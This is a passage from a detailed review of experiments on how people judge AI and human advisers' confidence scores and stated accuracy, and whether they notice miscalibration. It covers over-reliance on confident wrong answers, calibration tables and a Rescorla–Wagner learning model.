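In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One made moderate, reasonably well-calibrated judgements, and the other made extreme, overconfident ones. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been right more often. Price and Stone proposed that people use a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that more confident advisers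 are better.

Yes-or-no forecasts make this result harder to interpret. When a stock rose, an adviser who had given it a 95% chance was both more confident and closer to the truth than one who had given it 65%, so people who preferred extreme numbers may partly have been rewarding good forecasts. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, avoided this problem by varying confidence and accuracy separately. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photos. An adviser then gave a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be right. Confident advisers averaged 95% and unconfident ones 30%. Each adviser was either right on five photos in a row or wrong on all five.

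Sah and colleagues wanted to separate the confidence heuristic from a rival explanation, the presumption of calibration. Under this explanation, people assume that an adviser's confidence matches their accuracy until they see evidence, and then go by the evidence. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until people can see how often the adviser was right. They then differ, because someone using the heuristic may still favour the confident adviser.

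In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each photo, and the results supported the presumption of calibration. On average, participants moved 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's estimate and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. They rated the confident adviser who was always wrong as the least credible. But the mismatch between that adviser's confidence and accuracy was as large as it could be. An adviser who was right 95% of the time would miss five in a row about three times in ten million, so the study provides little evidence about ten-point gaps.

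The second study, with 377 people, varied access to the adviser's record. Some participants got free feedback on the adviser, some got none, and some could buy feedback before each photo for one lottery ticket. A perfect estimate earned two tickets. The table shows how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate, on average, as a share of the distance to it.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
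|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% (difference not significant) |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

Without feedback, participants couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones and followed both to the same extent. They trusted a confident, accurate adviser less than participants with free feedback did (credibility ratings of 3.5 against 4.4), but relied on the advice about as much (moving 89% of the way towards it, against 84%).

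Confidence also made people less interested in the record. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one, and they bought it 0.63 times on average rather than 1.58. Whether the adviser was actually right had no effect on purchases. For someone who believes the 95%, not paying is sensible, since there seems to be little left to find out. But an overconfident adviser is the one whose record would be most worth seeing. Among people who never bought feedback, those with a confident adviser moved 83% of the way and those with an unconfident one 42%. Among buyers, confidence made no difference. (People chose for themselves whether to buy, so buyers may have been more sceptical from the start.)

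People don't always prefer more confident advisers. According to the more recent *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself seems very certain. Advisers who make several predictions can also seem more expert by varying their confidence, even if this lowers their average confidence. An AI whose confidence scores vary may gain credibility in the same way, whether or not the changes track its accuracy.

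### Whether people presume the same of machines

People seem to expect machines to be confident even before seeing a score. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments comparing how people judged humans and machines that behaved alike. In the first, 113 participants watched "another person" and "a robot" decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. The same rules generated both agents' accuracy and response times, but participants gave the robot an average of 54 and the person 46.

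The difference persisted when Colombatto and Fleming called the machine a "computer algorithm" and removed the pictures of the agents. It was smaller in a quiz about countries' populations (63 against 59) and not significant overall in a task about reading emotions from faces. In the experiment on advice, participants also changed their answers more often when the advice came from an algorithm than from a person.

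The pattern across tasks suggested that people see machines as confident where they expect them to be accurate. Colombatto and Fleming tested this by showing participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, with feedback on every choice. They then made the algorithms equally accurate, stopped the feedback and asked participants to rate each algorithm's confidence. The algorithm that had started out better was rated 58.9 and the other 55.1. Prior beliefs about accuracy therefore affect how confident a machine seems, though a 25-point difference in accuracy changed the ratings by less than four points. Colombatto and Fleming think a general tendency to see AI as more confident probably also contributes.

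Price and Stone's students inferred accuracy from confidence, while these participants did the reverse. Both inferences make sense only if confidence and accuracy go together. Someone who assumes they do has no reason to look for a mismatch, and will see nothing unusual in a high confidence score from a machine.

None of the agents in these experiments stated any confidence, so participants had to form their own expectations. A displayed score of 60% might correct those expectations at once. The difference between human and machine also shrank as participants watched more choices, but it didn't disappear.

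### Following high scores and doubting low ones

When an AI displays its confidence, people act on it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 online workers predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, the workers made 40 predictions, and each time could keep their own answer or take the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, worded as "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". Zhang and colleagues had checked that these scores matched the model's accuracy, and drew cases equally from five confidence levels.

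Workers who saw no scores switched to the AI about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw scores switched significantly more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same for workers who had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its answer.

However, the scores didn't make the workers' final answers more accurate. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Doubting its low-confidence answers therefore didn't help, because the workers' own answers to those hard cases were even less accurate. When the AI's confidence was high, the workers mostly agreed with it already, so they had few chances to improve by switching to its answer.

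The workers also had more information than a bare score. The wording made a claim about the AI's record on similar people, which is close to a stated accuracy, and feedback after every case gave them some chance to check it. A designer would want users of a well-calibrated AI to behave as these workers did, but the same behaviour would hurt them if the scores were wrong. Suppose an AI marks a group of yes-or-no answers at 90%, a user is right on 70% of the same cases, and their errors are independent. If the 90% is accurate, the AI will be right in 79% of their disagreements. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, it will be right in 39% of them, and a user who switches because of the score will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

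### When the confident answers are wrong

Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when an AI gives wrong answers with high confidence. Their 184 participants answered 20 five-option logic puzzles. After each answer, they saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of puzzles without help, so an AI that was right half the time could still help.

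Five suggestions had medium confidence. Fregosi and colleagues classified the other 15 one by one:

| AI's answer | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Calibrated" | "Miscalibrated" |
| Wrong | "Miscalibrated" | "Calibrated" |

After participants saw the AI's suggestion, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the seven miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

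Fregosi and colleagues measured over-reliance as the odds that participants who started with the right answer ended with a wrong one when the AI was wrong. These odds were 0.14 on calibrated puzzles, a probability of about one in eight, and 0.46 on miscalibrated ones, about one in three. They measured under-reliance as the odds that participants who started with a wrong answer still had one after the AI suggested the right one. These odds were 0.54 on calibrated puzzles, a probability of about one in three, and 6.29 on miscalibrated ones, more than four in five. A broader measure of appropriate reliance, which also credited sensible changes in participants' own confidence, fell from 0.47 on calibrated puzzles to 0.25 on miscalibrated ones.

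These effects are large, but "calibration" is the wrong name for what produced them, because calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and this classification would count each of those wrong answers as miscalibrated. For all its answers to count as calibrated, an AI would have to be always sure when right and always unsure when wrong, which is perfect discrimination. Fregosi and colleagues nearly make this point when they equate miscalibrated scores with "poor metacognitive sensitivity", a psychologists' term for weak discrimination.

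Because of this classification, the reliance results for miscalibrated and calibrated answers also repeat a simpler comparison between high and low confidence. Over-reliance can occur only when the AI is wrong, and among wrong answers "miscalibrated" just means "high confidence". The over-reliance figures are therefore the same in both comparisons, 0.46 for high confidence and 0.14 for low. The under-reliance figures are nearly the same too, at 0.53 for high confidence and 5.96 for low. Fregosi and colleagues therefore found, as Zhang and colleagues had, that people follow confident answers and discount unconfident ones, and they showed how much harm this does when the labels are misleading.

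Participants couldn't have avoided that harm by learning to correct for a bias, because the AI wasn't consistently overconfident or underconfident. The label fitted the answer for only eight of the 15 suggestions labelled high or low, which is little better than chance. Participants would have done best to ignore the labels, but they evidently didn't.

Differences between the puzzles could also explain the results, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order and each puzzle came with only one kind of suggestion. If wrong answers were more tempting on some puzzles than on others, this would look like an effect of the labels. The results hint at this. If the labels alone determined over-reliance, the figure for medium confidence should have fallen between those for low and high confidence, but it was the lowest, at 0.07. The confidence intervals are narrow because there were many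 participants, and they don't account for the small number of puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend random orders and "probabilistic calibration" in future studies. A study that gave different people overconfident and well-calibrated versions of the same AI would come closer to measuring calibration.

Participants rated the AI slightly more useful on puzzles where its confidence was calibrated than on those where it was miscalibrated (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues take this as a sign that people sensed the miscalibration without being told about it. Participants may have done so, since the right answer to a logic puzzle is often easy to recognise once someone suggests it. But the ratings differed much more between high and low confidence (2.48 against 1.87).

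### How the AI's confidence changes the user's

Users who get no feedback have to judge an AI against their own answers and sense of how hard the task is. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found evidence that the AI's confidence scores also change how hard the task seems. They asked 270 people to predict incomes from census data in three stages of 40 cases. Participants worked alone in the first and third stages. In the second, they gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated 80.4% confidence on average.

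Li and colleagues measured how far each participant's average confidence in their own answers was from the AI's 80.4%. The distance shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations when the AI joined in, and was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start in the third stage, after the AI had been removed. The AI's role (advising the participant, sharing the decision, or deciding alone while the participant watched) made no significant difference. When the AI was an adviser, participants' confidence was on average 7.9 points from the AI's for their first answers and 3.0 points for their final answers.

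Participants' accuracy without help stayed at about 64%. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level of confidence made them more overconfident. More accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17), but Li and colleagues detected no such relationship in the later stages.

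This could weaken detection in two ways. A user who has become 80% sure on a task will not find it odd when an AI states 80% confidence, even if both are right less often than that. Users who come to overrate their own accuracy can also mistake a well-calibrated AI for an overconfident one, as in the agreement calculations above. Li and colleagues used a well-calibrated AI, so they didn't directly test either effect on detection.

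Among the 90 participants whose AI was an adviser, those with a higher ECE for their own confidence were more likely to fail to follow its correct advice and had lower final accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that people who had become overconfident saw less need to listen. These results are correlations, so other differences between participants may explain them.

The evidence for alignment is incomplete because every participant saw the same AI. Most started out less confident than the AI, so anything that made them more confident over time, such as practice or an AI that often agreed with them, would also have brought them closer to 80%. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident. This supports alignment, but people with unusually high scores tend to score lower on a second measurement anyway. A comparison group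 whose AI averaged 65% confidence would settle the question, because under alignment those participants should end up less confident than the others.

Half the participants learned after each case whether they had been right and, in the second stage, whether the AI had been right too. This feedback weakened the alignment between their confidence and the AI's. In the second stage, the gap between the two shrank by 0.32 standard deviations with feedback and by 0.53 without it. In the third stage, participants without feedback were still 0.41 standard deviations closer to the AI's confidence than at the start, while those with feedback were no longer significantly closer. Li and colleagues attribute this to participants adjusting their confidence to their own results, which for most of them were well below the AI's 80%.

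## A stated accuracy figure beside the confidence score

A user can estimate an AI's bias by averaging its confidence scores and subtracting its stated accuracy. Suppose an AI gives ten answers confidence scores of 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 85%, 85%, 80%, 80%, 75% and 75%, and the screen shows an accuracy of 72%. The scores average 84%, so the AI seems overconfident by 12 points.

Comparing the AI's average confidence with a stated accuracy figure takes far fewer cases than learning from individual outcomes, as Li and Steyvers' participants had to. With ten scores as close together as these, a user can estimate the average to within about five points. A user with only outcome feedback would need about 83 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the same gap. The user needs fewer cases with a stated figure because someone else has already checked the AI's answers, so the comparison is only as reliable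 as that check. A figure of 72% has a margin of error of about four points if it comes from 500 answers, and about 20 points if it comes from 20 answers.

### What a single figure hides

A user can get the average gap right and still correct every score wrongly. Suppose the AI marks half its answers 95% and gets 71% of them right, and marks the other half 73% and gets 73% right, so only the 95% scores need correcting. Its confidence averages 84% and its accuracy is 72%, so the gap is again 12 points. A user who takes 12 points off every score will read 95% as 83%, which is still 12 points too high, and 73% as 61%, which is 12 points too low.

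An accuracy figure measured on easier questions can make a well-calibrated AI look miscalibrated. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and its confidence scores match those rates. If the company tested it on a set of questions that were 80% easy, its stated accuracy will be 84%. A user whose own questions are 30% easy will see confidence scores that average 69% and conclude that the AI is underconfident by 15 points. If the AI instead gave every answer 84% confidence, its scores would match its stated accuracy, but it would be overconfident by 15 points on this user's questions.

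### When the two numbers conflict

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, showed people an AI's stated accuracy together with its confidence scores. They gave 1,224 online workers 40 of the speed-dating prediction tasks that Lu and Yin had also used. In each task, a worker made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and confidence score, made a final prediction, and then estimated the chance that the AI was right. Every task included a reminder of the AI's stated accuracy.

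Rechkemmer and Yin varied three things, which gave eight groups:

- **Confidence.** The scores were all between 50% and 80%, or all between 80% and 100%.
- **Stated accuracy.** Workers read that the AI had been right on 60% or 90% of a large earlier data set.
- **Observed accuracy.** The AI was right on 55% or 95% of the first 20 cases. Workers learned this total, and their own, only after finishing those cases.

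In the last 20 cases, every group saw the same predictions, 80% of them right, without feedback.

Half the workers therefore saw confidence scores that conflicted with the stated accuracy, and they could tell from any single score, without averaging. When the AI had high confidence and a stated accuracy of 60%, each score was at least 20 points above the stated figure. When it had low confidence and a stated accuracy of 90%, each score was at least 10 points below it.

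The table gives each factor's effect as the difference, in standard deviations, between the high and low groups. The first-half results come from the four groups whose AI was right 55% of the time.

| Measure | Confidence, first half | Stated accuracy, first half | Confidence, second half | Stated accuracy, second half | Observed accuracy, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed accuracy | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
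| Agreement with the AI | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

Confidence reliably affected only believed accuracy, and it affected that more than stated accuracy did. In the first-half analysis, Rechkemmer and Yin found that the level of confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in believed accuracy, while stated accuracy accounted for under 2% (eta squared of 0.111 and 0.016). High confidence scores raised believed accuracy by about seven points, while raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% added less than three.

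If workers had noticed the conflict and trusted the record, their estimates would have risen by about 30 points with the stated accuracy and hardly at all with the confidence scores. (Giving the scores some weight is reasonable, since high scores might mean the current cases are easier than those behind the record.) The actual estimates were quite different, which suggests that most workers did not use the record to correct the scores.

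One result suggested that some people noticed the conflict between the AI's confidence and its stated accuracy. High confidence raised how accurate people believed the AI was more when the stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%, as it would if they discounted confident predictions from an AI with a poor record. But this interaction accounted for less than 1% of the variation, and it could also mean that a good record and high scores reinforce each other without anyone noticing a conflict.

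The way Rechkemmer and Yin asked about belief may have exaggerated the effect of the confidence score. Workers saw the AI's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that its prediction was right, then gave their own estimate on the same scale. As Rechkemmer and Yin point out, workers may have based their estimates on the AI's. On the other measures, stated accuracy usually had the larger effect, perhaps because people treated it as a fact and the confidence score as the AI's guess. Rechkemmer and Yin never asked whether the AI was overconfident, so their experiment tests only indirectly whether people notice miscalibration.

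The second half gave workers an even better chance to notice a mismatch, because the new accuracy figure came from the same 20 cases as the scores they had just seen. Some workers saw an AI state at least 80% confidence in all 20 cases and then learned that it was right in 11, so they could tell it was overconfident by at least 25 points. The observed accuracy strongly affected trust and switching, but high confidence scores still made workers believe the AI was more accurate. Rechkemmer and Yin found no significant difference in this effect between AIs with good and bad results.

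Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people relied too much on a total from only 20 cases, but in some groups those 20 cases gave workers good reason to stop believing the 90% figure. An AI that is really 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer of 20 right only about six times in 100,000.

Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that people did follow high-confidence predictions more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that confidence matters more when it is the only indicator on the screen. Another difference is that Zhang and colleagues' participants saw both high and low scores and could treat them differently, whereas each of Rechkemmer and Yin's workers saw only one range and may not have known what counted as high.

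Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written statements were true, with help from an AI that was 54% or 89% accurate and had five levels of confidence. The researchers expected people to follow confident predictions more if the AI was accurate. People followed the more accurate AI more, but they deviated further from its predictions as its confidence rose, especially when it judged a statement to be a lie.

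Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overrating their ability to spot lies and partly to their reluctance to call someone a liar. The response scale may also have contributed. In the attention checks, participants had to set a slider to −20 and 33, so they probably answered on the same −50 to 50 scale as the AI. Someone with a moderate view who compromises with the AI will end up further from an extreme AI score than from a middling one, whatever they think of the AI's calibration.

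The attention checks also showed that some people forget the AI's stated accuracy. Of the 427 participants who passed the slider check, 52 (12%) could not pick it out from six options after the task. Loconte and colleagues excluded them, but designers can't exclude such users, who can't compare the AI's confidence with a figure they have forgotten.

### What people compare the record with

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three earlier experiments, without confidence scores, on how a stated accuracy affects people before and after they see the AI perform. These experiments also used 40 speed-dating predictions, and halfway through, users saw a summary of their own accuracy and the AI's.

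In the first experiment, 1,994 people read that the AI was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, or read nothing about its accuracy. In the first 20 cases, the stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often they switched to the AI's answer. Everyone then learned that the AI had been right on 80% of those cases, and in later cases the stated accuracy accounted for 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

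Nearly all the significant differences before the summary were between people who had read a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% and people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. Reading 70% instead of 60%, or 95% instead of 90%, therefore had little effect on behaviour. People might still notice a ten-point gap between accuracy and confidence, since they could see that 70% is more than 60% without acting on it, but these results give little reason to expect them to act on such a gap.

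The second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. The stated figure still mattered after people learned that the AI had been right on all of the first 20 cases, but it had no detectable effect after they learned that the AI had been right on only 55% of them. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues widened the gap by comparing 50% with 90%, and the stated figure mattered even after the poor result. Learning that the AI did poorly seems to weaken the effect of the stated accuracy without removing it.

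An exploratory analysis of Yin and colleagues' first two experiments suggests that people missed a mismatch between the AI's stated and observed accuracy because they compared its results with their own. In the first experiment, some people read that the AI was 95% accurate and then learned that it had been right on 16 of 20 cases. A 95%-accurate AI would do that badly less than 2% of the time, so comparing the two figures should have lowered their trust, but they agreed with the AI more often afterwards. Comparing the AI's results with their own could explain this, since only 68 of the 1,994 people had done as well as the AI.

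Comparing the AI's accuracy with one's own is the right way to decide whose answer to use. A user who is right 60% of the time should usually prefer an AI that is right 80% of the time, even if its maker promised 95%. But this comparison cannot reveal miscalibration, because it ignores how accurate the AI is claimed to be. People may still notice a very large mismatch between claimed and actual accuracy. When an AI with a stated accuracy of 90% was right on only 55% of the cases, people who had been right less often than the AI did not significantly increase their reliance on it.

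### Making the figure easier to understand

People might also ignore a percentage because they don't know what to make of it. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loans. The AI was right on seven. One group saw only its recommendation, a second also saw that it was 75% accurate, and a third saw this figure with an analogy that compared the AI's reliability with that of five-day weather forecasts or the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or with the punctuality of French trains.

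Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the AI. Final accuracy was 54% with the recommendation alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy. Participants could have reached 70% by always following the AI. These results fit Yin and colleagues' finding that stated accuracy figures of 60% or 70% made little difference.

Participants who knew the subject of their analogy well found the analogy more useful and felt they understood the system better, but He and colleagues didn't test their understanding. Of the 102 people who saw an analogy, 32 commented on it favourably and 57 unfavourably. Some critics thought the percentage was already clear. One person who distrusted weather forecasts said they distrusted the AI for the same reason, so the analogy had given them a worse estimate than the number alone would have. In a follow-up, 248 people saw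 all three analogies and relied on the AI about equally with each.

He and colleagues suspect that people underused the AI because they overrated their own skill at judging loans, though they didn't measure this. A newer result is consistent with this explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answer. The surer they were of their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting recommendation.

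An analogy, such as saying the AI is about as reliable as a weather forecast, would also do little to help users notice miscalibration. They need the 75% accuracy figure to compare with the AI's average confidence of 84%, and the analogy doesn't make that comparison easier.

### Telling users about the AI's limitations

Designers can also describe where an AI goes wrong. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK and an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how closely the photo resembled its training data, and a map of the areas that influenced the AI's prediction. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, but never learned the diagnosis.

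All participants received the AI's overall accuracy in an introduction. One group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction.

Ventura and colleagues use "trust calibration" to mean the match between a user's trust and the AI's performance. This is different from noticing that the AI is miscalibrated, because a user's trust can match an AI's accuracy even if the AI's own confidence is far too high. They measured the distance between each person's ratings and six benchmarks, including the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 cases that person saw. Compared with the group without examples, explaining the limitations made a significant difference to the case-by-case ratings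 on about half of these benchmarks. It had no significant effect on a general trust questionnaire once Ventura and colleagues allowed for participants' prior attitudes. Ratings also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction did. Participants saw one of five sets of cases. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the distance between trust and the benchmarks, and the introduction accounted for about 3%. They take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were.

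That reading is doubtful because most of the benchmarks changed with the set. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70 whatever they saw, they would look well calibrated on a set where the AI was 70% accurate and badly calibrated on one where it was 90% accurate. The actual ratings varied much less between sets than the benchmarks did, with the set accounting for only 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust and 0.2% in the trust questionnaire. Even the 6.4% could reflect differences in the scores on the screen, since participants got no feedback on which predictions were right.

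### Accuracy at each level of confidence

None of these experiments isolates whether people use a stated accuracy figure to detect miscalibration. Li and colleagues' photo task, first published in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), doesn't either, because it showed accuracy totals alongside a statement that told participants whether the AI was miscalibrated.

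A more informative record would show accuracy at each confidence level. For the AI that was overconfident only in its high scores, a two-row table would be enough: "marked 95%, right 71%" and "marked 73%, right 73%". Users would see which scores to correct without having to remember or average any. A calibration chart presents the same information as a curve. Two searches of a large preprint archive found no experiment that gave lay users such a table or chart, though psychology or medical journals may contain one. Rechkemmer and Yin call for a tool to help users track an AI's calibration and show how uncertain its estimate of that calibration is, but did not build or test one.

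An experiment could give some people the single figure and others the table, then ask how many of 100 answers marked 95% they expect to be right. It should include an AI whose overconfidence on some answers is balanced by underconfidence on others, because the table adds the most information in that case. The table would need more data than the single figure. If 500 test answers fall evenly into five rows, an accuracy of 72% in one row has a margin of error of about nine points.

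A designer with enough data to fill in the table could also correct the scores directly and show 71% where the AI had stated 95%. Users would then not have to detect the bias themselves, as long as their questions were like the test questions. The table would be most useful to anyone who can't change the scores, such as a hospital that buys a finished system and tests it on its own patients.

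## Feedback after each case

Participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment could learn how an AI's confidence related to its accuracy only from feedback. On each of the 50 trials, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots and saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

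Each participant worked with one of four AIs, all right half the time. The "standard" AI's confidence averaged 50%. Based on Li and Steyvers' settings, the overconfident AI averaged about 69% and the underconfident one about 31%. Both were therefore off by about 19 points, almost twice the gap in the photo task. The fourth AI's confidence was reversed, with high scores for wrong answers and low scores for right ones.

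| AI | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants improved significantly with all four AIs. At first, those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% for the standard AI. By the last ten trials, these figures had fallen to 19% and 18%, so the extra harm from overconfidence had almost disappeared.

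All participants had to learn that their AI's confidence scores were extremely informative, and much of the improvement came from this rather than from correcting a bias. Participants with the standard AI gained 24 points even though its average confidence already matched its accuracy.

### What the participants learned

The scores of the overconfident AI had an unusual relation to its accuracy. The following figures are this reference's own calculations from Li and Steyvers' settings:

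| Score on the screen | Share of trials | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 17% | Almost none |
| 50% | 16% | Almost none |
| 60% | 12% | 1% |
| 70% | 6% | 26% |
| 80% | 14% | 95% |
| 90% or more | 35% | Almost all |

This AI was overconfident on average, but its answers marked 80% confident were right more than 80% of the time. Participants only needed to learn to accept answers marked 80% or more and reject the rest, not how much to take off each score. The standard AI was not strictly calibrated either, since about 96% of its answers marked 60% were right.

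Evidence for the right cut-off builds up quickly. In 50 trials, a typical participant would see six answers marked 60%, nearly all of them wrong. If such answers were right 60% of the time, all six would be wrong about one time in 250. In the photo task, where the gap was ten points, evidence that strong would take well over 100 cases.

### A model of the learning

Li and Steyvers also built a mathematical model of how participants changed their minds. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 10% has about −2.2. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the participant's belief that the answer is right, the model assumes that

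$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The number *b* is baseline trust. When the AI states 50% confidence, the last term is zero and *b* alone determines the belief. The number *w* is sensitivity, or how strongly belief follows the score. If *w* is 0, the participant ignores the score, and if it is negative, the participant takes high confidence as a sign of error.

After each trial, the participant compares the belief with the result *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference is the prediction error, and it changes both numbers:

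$$\delta=g-v,\qquad b_{\text{new}}=b+\alpha_b\,\delta,\qquad w_{\text{new}}=w+\alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates *α* determine how much one result changes the participant's beliefs. The update rule is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists devised to explain conditioning. Because of the extra factor in the formula for *w*, the participant learns nothing about sensitivity from a score of 50% and learns the most from scores near 0% or 100%.

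Li and Steyvers estimated that participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. Suppose the AI states 90% confidence and is wrong, and both learning rates are 0.18, a value chosen here for illustration.

1. The log-odds of 90% are 2.197, so the participant's belief in log-odds is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.116. This is a probability of 0.89.
2. The AI was wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
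3. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.44.
4. Sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.197 = 0.34.
5. At the next answer marked 90%, the same formula with the new values gives a belief of about 0.76.

One error has therefore cut the participant's belief in an answer marked 90% by 13 points. It has also raised their belief in an answer marked 10% from 0.29 to 0.43, because they now see both high and low scores as less informative. That increase would be a poor response to an overconfident AI, whose low-scored answers are right even less often than the scores suggest.

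The learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for the overconfident AI avoid this problem. When that AI was wrong, the rate was 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. The table shows both sets of rates applied to the same error.

| Stated confidence | Belief before the error | After, with both rates at 0.18 | After, with the estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
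| 50% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

With the estimated rates, belief falls at every level, as correcting for overconfidence requires. The pattern was the opposite for the underconfident AI, and baseline trust changed most when the AI was right. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the results that tell them most about an AI's bias. But participants didn't know at the start which AI they had, so they can't have begun with different learning rates for each. The estimated rates may differ partly because a fixed rate is too simple a description of how people learn.

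The model matched participants' judgements on 75% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Li and Steyvers didn't test it against a simpler account in which people just move a cut-off up or down. The model's own averages can be turned into cut-offs, because a participant's belief passes 50% where the AI's log-odds equal −*b*/*w*. Average sensitivity rose from about 0.55 to 2.8 for the three AIs in this table:

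| AI | Baseline trust, first to last trial | Implied cut-off, first trial | Implied cut-off, last trial | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 to 0.27 | 25% | 48% | 50% |
| Overconfident | 0.62 to −1.9 | 24% | 66% | 75% |
| Underconfident | 0.57 to 2.5 | 26% | 29% | 25% |

These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that people corrected for overconfidence slightly too little. The evidence that people corrected for underconfidence is weaker than it seems. Participants were so willing to believe the AI at first that their cut-off already suited an underconfident AI, and the cut-off hardly moved. Their judgements improved because they applied it more consistently.

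### When high confidence means wrong

With the reversed AI, participants did worse than chance at first because they trusted its high scores. Li and Steyvers counted as non-learners those who judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. By this standard, 44% of the people with the reversed AI didn't learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. (Someone guessing at random would pass as a learner about 13% of the time, so the true figure may be slightly higher.)

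Both groups began with the usual belief that more confidence means more accuracy. By the end, the non-learners' average sensitivity to the AI's confidence was 0.01, so they were effectively ignoring it. Learners reached −2.15, so they treated high confidence as a warning. Many people can apparently notice that a confidence score is misleading without working out how to use it.

The other three conditions were also easier than most real work. Participants got feedback on every trial, which chatbot users rarely get, and the AI's scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. But the task was harder in one respect, because participants had no knowledge to draw on, whereas many real users can check at least some of the answers. Li and Steyvers also point out that everyone did the task in a single session, so it is unknown whether the learning lasts or carries over to other tasks.

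### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

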